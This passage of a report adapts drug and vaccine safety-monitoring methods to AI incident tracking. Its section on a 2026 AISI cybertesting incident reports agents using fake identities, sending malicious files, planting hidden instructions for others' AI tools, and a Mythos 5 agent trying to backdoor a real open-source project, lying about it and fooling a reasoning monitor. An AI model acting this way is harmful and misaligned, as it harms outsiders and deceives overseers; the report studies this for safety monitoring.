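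The limit is less reassuring when applied to future use. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations in a year and none of them leads to a particular catastrophe. Under the rule, the rate could still be as high as three per billion, so another year of the same use could bring up to three catastrophes on average. That figure would be the same for a million conversations a year or a trillion, because the maximum rate falls in proportion as the number of conversations rises. If use grew tenfold in the second year, the figure would be 30.

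The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported every case. If people report only 5% of cases, 300,000 uses without a report provide about as much evidence as 15,000 closely observed ones, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 5,000.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort AI harms into phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. They call the earliest phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that it may reflect poor detection. They tested this on self-driving cars by comparing the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage, with the collision reports that California requires from companies. Of 85 months, 46 fell in the "No Evidenced Occurrence" phase under the news-based data and none did under the mandatory reports. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Journalists would be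 unlikely to miss a catastrophe, but its precursors may be as easy to miss as minor collisions.

The rule is harder to apply to AI for other reasons too. A drug's 300,000 uses all involve the same substance, but a developer that replaces its model every month has to restart the count or assume that the old model's record applies to the new one. Copies of a model also share every flaw. If 1,000 copies respond identically to the same situation, 300,000 uses may amount to only 300 separate tests, and the upper limit becomes 1 in 100. Dangerous uses are not a random sample of all uses, either. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request until the model answers, and a million ordinary conversations provide little evidence about how likely that person is to succeed.

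An upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk of harm is useful for most drugs, even if it is imprecise. But if the first case of a harm might be a pandemic, counting disaster-free uses can't lower the limit enough, so a regulator needs some other kind of evidence.

### Hy's law

Drug regulators have such evidence for liver failure. Hyman Zimmerman, an American liver specialist, observed that 10% to 50% of patients died if a drug had damaged their liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice. Robert Temple of the FDA named the pattern "Hy's law" after him. FDA guidance from 2009 counts a trial patient as a case if three things are true:

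- Enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells have reached at least three times the upper limit of normal.
- Bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, is above twice its upper limit, and there is no sign that a blocked bile duct is responsible.
- Nothing else, such as viral hepatitis or another drug, explains the injury.

Raised liver enzymes in the blood are a sign that liver cells are dying, which a healthy liver can usually survive because it has a lot of spare capacity. Bilirubin builds up when the liver has lost too much of that capacity to clear it. A patient with both is already part of the way to liver failure.

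Suppose two of 2,000 trial patients meet the Hy's law criteria, a rate of 1 in 1,000, and nobody's liver fails. If about one in ten such cases is fatal or needs a transplant, the drug will cause severe liver injury in about 1 in 10,000 patients. The trial could not have shown this directly, since at that rate it had an 82% chance of including no severe case. By the rule of three, the absence of severe cases excludes only rates above about 1 in 670.

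With only two cases, the true rate of Hy's law cases could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 280 to 1 in 8,300, which puts severe injury between 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 83,000. Even so, the FDA treats two cases in a trial programme as a strong warning. A trial with no Hy's law cases is also more informative than one with no liver failures. If there are no Hy's law cases among 2,000 patients, their true rate is probably below 1 in 670, and the rate of severe injury below about 1 in 6,700.

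The method can be applied in hindsight to the diabetes drug troglitazone. In trials before its approval in 1997, 48 of 2,510 patients had liver enzymes above three times the upper limit of normal, and two developed jaundice and later recovered. By Zimmerman's ratio, about 1 in 12,500 patients would suffer severe liver injury. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000, after dozens of users had developed liver failure.

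Later studies put the ratio near the bottom of Zimmerman's range. In 2005, Björnsson and Olsson reviewed 784 Swedish reports of drug-induced jaundice and found that 12.7% of patients whose injury was mainly to liver cells had died or received a transplant. A Spanish registry reported 11.7% the same year. But the Swedish rate varied widely between drugs. Six of 15 patients died or received a transplant after halothane, an anaesthetic, compared with none of 32 after the antibiotic erythromycin.

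The ratio can also be wrong for other reasons. Doctors are probably more likely to report deaths than recoveries, which would make the ratio too high. Trial patients have regular blood tests and can stop the drug early, so fewer of them may go on to liver failure. A missed infection or gallstone can look like a Hy's law case, and some drugs raise bilirubin without harming the liver. Patients with cancer in the liver may have abnormal results before their first dose.

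Weaker signs are much less useful. Tacrine, an early drug for Alzheimer's disease, raised one liver enzyme to more than three times the upper limit of normal in about a quarter of 2,446 trial patients, but the change was almost always reversible. A regulator who applied the one-in-ten ratio to enzymes alone would have predicted severe injury in one patient in 40.

### A weaker precursor in the heart

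The QT interval is the time on a heart tracing from the start of the signal that makes the lower chambers contract to the end of their electrical recovery. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off torsades de pointes, a fast heart rhythm that may cause sudden death. Terfenadine, a popular allergy drug, did this mostly in people who could not break it down, such as those also taking the antifungal ketoconazole. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998. Since 2005, international guidance has asked companies to measure how most new drugs affect the interval. An average increase of about 5 milliseconds, on a normal interval of roughly 400, is enough to raise concern.

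For a single drug, a longer QT interval can mean a higher risk. According to the American label for the heart drug sotalol, torsades occurred in 1.3% of patients whose interval stayed below 500 milliseconds and in 10.8% of those whose interval exceeded 550.

The same lengthening of the QT interval can carry different risks in different drugs. Amiodarone, another heart drug, lengthens the interval considerably but rarely causes torsades, probably because its other effects on the heart protect against it. A longer interval is therefore a reason for regulators to examine a drug more closely, but they have no ratio like Zimmerman's for converting milliseconds into deaths. The tests can also lead companies to abandon safe drugs.

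### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

Safety engineers have argued about how minor accidents relate to serious ones since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published his accident triangle. He claimed that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by preventing small accidents. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and found one serious injury for every ten minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

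Fred Manuele, one of Heinrich's main critics, pointed out that nobody can check the original ratio because Heinrich's records have not survived. A ratio also doesn't establish that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. Any large company will have more paper cuts than explosions, but preventing paper cuts will not prevent explosions.

The data are mixed on whether more non-fatal incidents predict more deaths. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that Finnish construction had fewer deaths in the years when it had more non-fatal accidents, with a correlation of −0.82 between 1977 and 1991. Barnett and Wang found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had lower passenger death rates. Better reporting could explain part of both results, since careful companies may record more minor events. By contrast, Yorio and Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that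 sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows the danger of applying the accident triangle too broadly. Managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, but slips and falls have little to do with the pressure and liquid level in a tower.

Pharmacologists separate these cases into dose-related and idiosyncratic reactions. Dose-related reactions exaggerate a drug's normal effects and are common and fairly predictable. Warfarin prevents clots by slowing clotting, so it causes both bruises and fatal bleeding. If the average dose in a hospital is too high, bruises and fatal bleeds should both increase. Idiosyncratic reactions depend on something unusual about the patient, such as an immune response, and are rare at any normal dose. Penicillin commonly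 causes diarrhoea and rarely causes anaphylaxis, but a patient with diarrhoea is no more likely to have an anaphylactic reaction.

Liver failure from drugs taken at normal doses is mostly idiosyncratic, but Hy's law still predicts it because jaundice is a partial form of the same injury in the same patient. Diarrhoea and anaphylaxis, by contrast, come from different processes. Similarly, the antipsychotic clozapine causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells in a little under 1% of patients, and regular blood counts can detect the fall before an infection kills the patient. A precursor is useful if it is an earlier stage of the grave harm or a product of the same cause, and its frequency alone cannot show whether it is either.

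### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, accidentally obtained something close to a precursor rate for AI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents attack them and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

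On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and used software and experts to review all 122 runs. In ten runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. The 19 actions included using fake identities, sending messages with malicious files, and hiding instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

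In the worst run, an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, spent 34 hours trying to insert malware into a real open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent chose the project because its name matched a keyword in the exercise. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided.

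The table combines AISI's figures with the count of Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The ranges are 95% intervals, and the figure for the five other models comes from the rule of three.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
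| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below about 7% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

These figures are much better than a count of complaints. AISI knew how many runs there were and examined all of them, so it has a denominator and few missing cases. Runs are the right unit to count, since most of the 19 actions came from one agent's campaign. But the ranges are probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left.

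### Why the rate does not convert

Under the two-part severity test for fast reporting, the attack on the open-source project would be reported to a regulator because of the harm it could have caused. Estimating how often such an attack would end in catastrophe is much harder. Zimmerman's ratio came from patients who died as well as those who recovered, but none of AISI's ten runs ended in disaster. With ten runs, the upper limit on the chance of disaster per run is 26%. The true figure could be one in a billion, so multiplying 8% by this unknown chance doesn't give a usable estimate.

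The 8% was also measured under one set of conditions. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI doesn't think that these factors fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the live monitoring and tighter control of internet access that AISI then introduced before resuming most of the evaluations it had paused. Conditions would be different again in a hospital that used Mythos 5 with its filters on.

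Different models also behave very differently under the same conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, which spread malware through software that other people install, newer OpenAI models completed attacks more often. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A rate measured for this year's model may therefore be several times too high or too low for next year's.

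An estimated incident rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted in the denominator. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, a rate of about one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Counting the seven runs from all four incidents against those 481 million transcripts gives a rate of about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody, so including them lowers the rate but doesn't mean the models are safer.

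### What a validated AI precursor would need

Hy's law has a strict definition, a known biological link to liver failure, and a ratio that several research groups have checked. An AI precursor would need equivalents of all three, and would have to meet two further requirements that don't apply to liver injury.

1. **A definition that reviewers apply consistently.** It should state what an agent did, such as using a password outside the systems it had permission to enter, and what would exclude a case, such as an instruction to do so.
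2. **Detection that doesn't rely on the model's own account.** A liver can't argue that its enzymes are harmless. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's most serious break-in, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the target was simulated.
3. **A denominator of real opportunities.** Developers would need to count the runs in which the agent could have done the act, separately for each model version and set of safeguards.
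4. **Evidence of a shared cause.** If a change in training reduces the precursor, it should also reduce the graver behavior.
5. **A ratio that predicts.** Researchers would have to estimate it from some models and then check it on models they had not used.

The item about the model's own account matters because models often claim that a target is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. It advises evaluators to count the behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a test. That is sensible for a definition, but the rate in a simulation may still differ from the real-world rate.

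Researchers can't complete the last item for a catastrophe, since there are no cases from which to calculate a ratio. They could do part of it by dividing the path to catastrophe into stages. For an agent, these might be an attempt to enter an outside system, a successful entry, damage to that system, and damage to many systems at once. Simulations can provide a rate for the early stages, and real incidents can show how often attempts succeed if researchers also count the failed ones. Anthropic's seven runs can't show this because Anthropic selected incidents in which the model had got in. Researchers would still have to use judgment for the last stage, but only about that one step.

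### Which everyday harms share a cause with grave ones

Most AI reports will describe routine harms, so it would help to know which of them to watch as precursors of more serious harm. The table gives plausible pairings, but none has the kind of evidence that supports Hy's law.

| Everyday event | Graver harm | Shared cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files or borrows a password to finish a task | An agent damages many outside systems | Plausible: it pursues the task past the limits of its permission |
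| A chatbot flatters a user and agrees with false beliefs | A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Plausible: it has learned to please the user |
| A reworded request gets past a filter on a minor topic | A model gives usable help towards a weapon | Partial: the safeguard may be the same, but the model must also know enough |
| A chatbot invents a court citation | A clinical tool invents a dose that kills a patient | Plausible: it produces a convincing answer without a source |
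| A chatbot invents a court citation | An engineered pandemic | Unlikely: invented steps would hinder the person making the weapon |
| An assistant is slow or refuses a harmless request | Any of the above | Unlikely |

Invented citations appear twice because a precursor helps predict only particular harms. A developer that halved its rate of invented citations could reasonably expect fewer invented doses, but it would repeat BP's mistake if it took the improvement as evidence that its agents were less likely to attack other people's computers.

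The pairing in the first row has the best support. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness in earlier system cards, including a model's use of low-level access to search for users' credentials. It considers the break-ins more severe examples of known failures, which fits the idea that the small events came first. But Anthropic made this connection after the break-ins. System cards describe many odd behaviors, and nobody has counted how many never led to anything worse, as happened with tacrine's enzyme results.

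The same kind of incident can also have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was within the scope of the test. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An incident database might give both incidents the same code, but clearer instructions would probably prevent far more incidents like Opus 4.7's than like Mythos 5's.

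Researchers could test whether an everyday event predicts a grave one by measuring both in the same models, with the grave event simulated. If agents that borrow passwords more often in office work also attack outsiders more often in tests, the everyday rate helps estimate the risk of the grave event. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models also scored best on a separate test of biased reasoning, so the two measures were correlated, but three models are too few to establish a ratio between them.

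Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test, which should catch the same failure in future models. AISI considers finding failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and unsolved problem.

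## Testing a signal against exposure and linked records

To confirm most signals, regulators must compare how often the harm occurs among people who used the product and among similar people who did not. Reporting databases can supply neither rate. Drug regulators therefore turn to medical records, where they can count users, cases and people who stayed well. The nearest equivalent for AI is the log of conversations and actions that each provider keeps.

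### What a report database lacks

Suppose 30 of every million people fall ill in the three weeks after a vaccination, compared with 10 of every million similar unvaccinated people. The vaccine has tripled the rate and caused about 20 extra cases per million, which doctors and patients can weigh against its benefits. A regulator with six reports could not work out either figure, because most cases go unreported, the number of people vaccinated may be unknown, and nobody files reports about the unvaccinated.

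COVID-19 vaccines were a partial exception. The National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), part of a review of the CDC's vaccine-safety work, explains that federal rules required clinics to record each dose with the recipient's age and sex, the manufacturer and the dose number, so the CDC could calculate reports per million doses. It relied on these rates more than on the PRR, which was hard to interpret while people were reporting far more than usual. But the rates depended on who chose to report. Because so many cases go unreported, CDC staff treated a reported rate close to an illness's normal rate as a warning.

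A few harms can be linked to a product without a comparison group, such as anaphylaxis within minutes of an injection or the clotting syndrome after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But most suspected reactions are illnesses that also occur in people who never used the product.

### The Vaccine Safety Datalink and Sentinel

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up in 1990, connects the records of large American healthcare organisations. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 member sites, of which 11 supply records and two supply expertise. The network covers more than 12 million people, about 3.5% of the US population. Each person has a study number that links their enrolment, vaccination, prescription and diagnosis files. Researchers can therefore find everyone who had a seizure seven to ten days after a vaccination, whether a clinic or a hospital treated them.

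The organisations keep their own records. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that a coordinating centre sends the same program to every site. Each site runs it behind its own firewall and returns only the data the study needs. For weekly monitoring, that means five to ten items, such as how many people had the vaccine that week and how many then received a particular diagnosis, by age and sex. Davis, who helped build the system, thinks it worked partly because researchers resisted asking for more. Every extra breakdown would have taken programmers' time at every site.

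The FDA's Sentinel system uses a similar arrangement, mainly for drugs. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build it, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Some researchers argue that the risk was visible up to four years before the withdrawal. The law set a target of 100 million people by 2012, and the FDA announced the full system in 2016. Sentinel relies largely on insurance claims, which record diagnoses, procedures and dispensed prescriptions. Its data format overlaps heavily with the Datalink's, and several organisations contribute to both.

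Weekly monitoring remains mostly a vaccine method. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, searched for studies published between 2018 and July 2024 and found 18 that met their criteria, all on vaccines. The reviewers, who all work for Pfizer, note that a vaccine is a single exposure on a known day and that most suspected reactions follow within weeks. Millions of people receive a new vaccine within months, so evidence builds up quickly. A drug, by contrast, may damage the kidneys only after a patient has taken it for years.

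### Testing every week

Weekly checks with an ordinary significance test would produce too many false alarms. To avoid this, the Datalink's researchers initially used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each check, the test compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, one that the vaccine adds no risk and another that it multiplies the risk by an amount the analyst chose in advance.

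That choice could reverse the conclusion. Suppose analysts expect 100 cases and find 120. That count is about 6.5 times as likely if the vaccine raises the risk by 20% as if it has no effect, but millions of times less likely if the vaccine doubles the risk than if it has no effect. An analyst testing for a doubled risk would therefore conclude that the vaccine was safe, while one testing for a 20% increase would find some evidence of harm.

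The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff removed the choice with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. It compares "no extra risk" with whatever increase best fits the data so far. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the version for counts of rare events. If O is the number of cases so far and E is the number expected without any effect, the test statistic is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

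LLR = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E) when O is greater than E, and 0 otherwise

Analysts signal if the LLR reaches a threshold set before monitoring begins. To set it, they simulate perhaps a million monitoring periods in which the vaccine has no effect on risk, record the highest LLR in each, and choose a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. If monitoring ends at ten expected cases, the threshold is about 3.5. The table uses a hypothetical vaccine with one expected case every four weeks.

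| Week | Expected cases so far | Actual cases so far | LLR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 | No |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 | No |
| 16 | 4 | 11 | 4.1 | Yes |

A one-off test would have flagged a signal in week 8, because when analysts expect two cases, chance alone produces six or more only 1.7% of the time. Analysts who test every week have to wait for stronger evidence.

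The test depends on the expected count, which usually comes either from past rates in the same database or from similar people over the same weeks. Past rates provide more cases but may be out of date. In early tests of weekly monitoring, the Datalink's researchers found that a newer whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, the opposite of what trials had shown. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because the health plans were collecting data more thoroughly. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

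Late records cause a different error, because missing diagnoses make a vaccine seem safer than it is. Some Datalink studies therefore wait 12 weeks before analysing each period. During the pandemic, researchers instead used past delays to estimate how many diagnoses had yet to arrive. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests also assume that data from earlier analyses will not change, but sites may add or correct records later.

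### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

By April 2021, Israel's health ministry was examining cases of myocarditis in young men who had received Pfizer's vaccine. On 27 April the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that the agency had looked for a signal in American data and found none. The replay of the VAERS reports would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March, but its designers already knew which illness to look for.

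Cases appeared in both VAERS and the Datalink in May, and the CDC issued interim clinical guidance on 17 May. The agency's vaccine advisers reviewed the evidence on 23 June. By then, VAERS had received about 41 reports per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, compared with about four in females of the same age and two in older men. The FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines on 25 June, six months after vaccination began and 59 days after Walensky's statement.

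The Datalink's weekly test contributed less than its design would suggest. In September 2021, Nicola Klein and colleagues published its results for 6.2 million people. In the main analysis, which covered all ages and the three weeks after each dose, the combined rate of myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) never crossed the threshold for a signal. When the researchers looked only at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after a dose, they found about six extra cases per million doses.

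The main analysis had diluted the effect. Suppose a million people receive a dose, the normal rate over three weeks is 10 cases per million, and 50,000 of the recipients are young men. Without a vaccine effect, the young men would have 0.5 cases. If the vaccine causes 2.5 extra cases among them, their rate is six times normal, but the total rises only from 10 to 12.5. Weekly monitoring can miss a large risk in a small group unless analysts have planned in advance to test that group separately.

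Matthew Oster and colleagues later published rates for narrower groups, using VAERS reports from December 2020 to August 2021 and the national count of doses. The table gives their results for the week after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine.

| Group | Reports per million doses | Cases normally expected per million |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Boys aged 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
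| Men aged 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.8 |

According to the National Academies, the Datalink's rate after a second mRNA dose was about 137 cases per million for boys aged 12 to 15 and 9.3 for girls. The VAERS rate for those boys was about half the Datalink rate, although the two studies covered different periods. That share is high for VAERS, probably because doctors had heard about the problem by then. The reports were enough to identify the group at risk, but a parent weighing the vaccine against the disease needed the higher rate from health records.

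### The 1999 rotavirus vaccine

The RotaShield signal was easier to confirm. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by the time the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999, three months after the CDC suspended its use. Formal studies found that intussusception was over 20 times as common 3 to 14 days after vaccination as in unvaccinated infants, according to Davis. The best-known estimate was one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated, which would mean about 50 to 100 cases in all.

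Nearly every RotaShield recipient was an infant in the age group at risk, so no large population of unaffected people diluted the effect. Adolescent boys and young men, by contrast, were a small share of mRNA vaccine recipients, and the youngest boys became eligible only in May 2021.

In 2003 researchers replayed old Datalink records week by week to see what the new monitoring system would have shown had it existed at the time. It detected the RotaShield problem relatively easily. As with the VAERS replay, the researchers already knew about the problem, and they had chosen one of the strongest vaccine effects on record.

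### What linked records miss

The Datalink is too small to reliably detect the rarest harms. If its members had received 3.5% of the 18.6 million Johnson & Johnson vaccine doses, they would have had only about two of the 60 clotting cases. VAERS, which covers the whole country, found the clotting syndrome first. But the Datalink confirmed a higher rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the same vaccine, about 20 times the rate after mRNA vaccines. The CDC's advisers heard about the weekly results in December 2021, six months after an expert group first discussed the reports.

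Weekly testing also produces signals that later disappear. In January 2023 the Datalink showed 130 strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after Pfizer's updated booster, compared with 92 in the following three weeks. The excess went away as more data arrived, and Medicare records, VAERS and foreign data did not confirm it.

A signal that fades can still reflect a smaller risk. Gandhi and colleagues describe how an early fivefold excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the shingles vaccine Shingrix did not last. But the FDA added a warning about the syndrome in 2021, after a study of Medicare patients found about three extra cases per million doses. Weekly monitoring included too few cases to detect an excess that small.

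The records themselves also have gaps. The Datalink covers people with insurance and can miss a vaccination that a member received elsewhere and never claimed for. If a vaccination and an allergic reaction have the same date, the electronic files may not show which came first. Sentinel depends on insurance claims, which usually omit medicines bought without a prescription and give little detail about how severe an illness was.

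Sentinel's pilot programme produced its best-known result on dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After the drug's launch in 2010, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. A quick analysis of insurance claims and administrative data in 2012 found less bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors rarely reported bleeding from warfarin because they had known about that risk for decades. The analysis corrected the false impression this created, but it did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a larger FDA study of older Medicare patients, which did adjust for them, found 28% more bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes and deaths. Analysts can therefore get a misleading answer by comparing unlike patients, even when their records contain nearly every case.

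### Self-driving cars with and without a denominator

Self-driving cars are one kind of AI for which researchers can measure exposure, because California requires companies that test them to report the miles they drive each year. The companies must also report every collision. Abraham and colleagues used both the mileage and the collision reports when they compared the state's records with the press-based AI Incident Database.

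Their framework has six phases:

1. **No Evidenced Occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident.
2. **Rare Occurrence:** incidents are sporadic and their rate is very low.
3. **Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic and Unmitigated:** the rate has settled at a high level and controls have not reduced it.
5. **Endemic and Mitigated:** incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
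6. **Rare and Mitigated:** controls work and incidents are infrequent and mild, though still possible.

Each phase suggests a different response. For example, a regulator might only monitor a harm in the second phase but immediately investigate one in the third.

Shifting one of the two monthly counts by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match, so slow reporting does not explain their weak correlation (0.123). Abraham and colleagues then used the same rules to assign a phase to each month in both series. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

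Some disagreement was unavoidable because 46 of the 85 months had no press-reported incident and so could not match California's records. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The exact figures are less certain because the paper's dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74 months, not 85.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the press-based database was essentially flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, chance would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time. These data are compatible with safer cars, no change, or even a small deterioration. Abraham and colleagues are more confident when they attribute the volume of incidents to the growth of driving.

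Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot assign phases from press reports alone and that experts should make the final judgment, using the models as one input. An expert would know, for instance, that a human driver was supervising the Teslas in the database and would exclude them. They read the remaining reports and identified Waymo's first recorded Californian crash in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the moments when risk changed most.

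This is a weak test of expert judgment. Abraham and colleagues made the judgments themselves, already knowing the industry's history, instead of asking an independent panel. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars less safe, so that total risk depends mainly on miles driven. An expert who reasons this way can notice that a company has put more cars on the road but will overlook a software update that makes each car more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects changes in deployment, and that they would need mileage data to detect changes in risk per mile.

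Most AI has no equivalent of California's mileage reports for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. This estimate can include people who never use the tools and miss criminals who use them every day without bookmarking them.

### What providers have published from their logs

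For chatbots and agents, the provider's logs come closest to linked health records. They can show how many people used a model version, what they asked and what it answered or did. Dai and colleagues describe a study of a ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Researchers could have noticed the change almost as it happened, but without usage data they could not tell how common such use was or whether the model had caused the increase.

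In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI worked with clinicians to define the signs and used software to estimate how often they occurred.

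OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measured them could have a large effect on the figures. For example, if 560,000 of 800 million users have signs of psychosis, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else, it will flag about 1.3 million people, more than twice the true number. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to repeat the measurement, so outsiders cannot tell how well it corrected for such errors.

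Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT made anybody worse, since some users are already unwell when they turn to it. The figures are most useful as a denominator because they indicate how many conversations could go badly. Mengesha and colleagues needed such a denominator for their estimates of harmful replies.

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. It takes a fixed batch of conversations, has Claude summarise each one, groups similar summaries with a standard clustering method and has Claude write a label for each group. Staff see the groups instead of the conversations. Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics and reported that it recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. No outside body has repeated the test on real conversations, which are messier.

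Clio could help a regulator notice a new routine harm, such as many people suddenly asking about a medicine the model describes wrongly. It is poorly suited to detecting single grave events. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few users, so it would discard the first case of an unprecedented harm. It also groups conversations by what they have in common, so a dangerous answer to an ordinary question may end up in the same group as thousands of safe ones.

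### Queries without custody

Outsiders could follow Sentinel's model and use these logs without collecting them. A public body would write a query, and each provider would run it on its own servers and return only totals. The FDA pays a research institute in Boston to coordinate Sentinel. A regulator, a public testing body such as AISI, or a university group under contract could run an AI version. Whoever runs it would need legal authority to require answers, staff who can write the queries, and no financial stake in any provider.

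The providers would first have to agree on a common format. A minimal record for each conversation or agent run could include the date, exact model version, application, tools available, broad age group if known, and any safety flags. If a regulator suspected that a new version was recommending dangerous doses, it could then ask every provider how many conversations each week were about medicines, and in how many of those the model recommended more than a drug's maximum dose.

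The weekly test would work as it does for vaccines. If the old version made the error once in 20,000 such conversations, the regulator would expect three errors in 60,000 conversations with the new version. If it found ten, the LLR would be 10 × ln(10 ÷ 3) − 7 = 5.0, above a threshold of 3.5. Unlike complaints, this result would not depend on which users chose to report, and the provider could withdraw the update within days. The regulator would have to use the same software to detect errors in both versions, or better detection might be mistaken for a worse model, as happened with the seizure records.

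The insurers and hospitals that run the FDA's Sentinel queries didn't make the drugs, so they have little to lose from a bad result. Sentinel depends on this separation, which AI lacks. An AI provider would be searching for faults in its own product, and it could decide how long to keep logs and how to label them. It would also see each query before anyone else saw the results.

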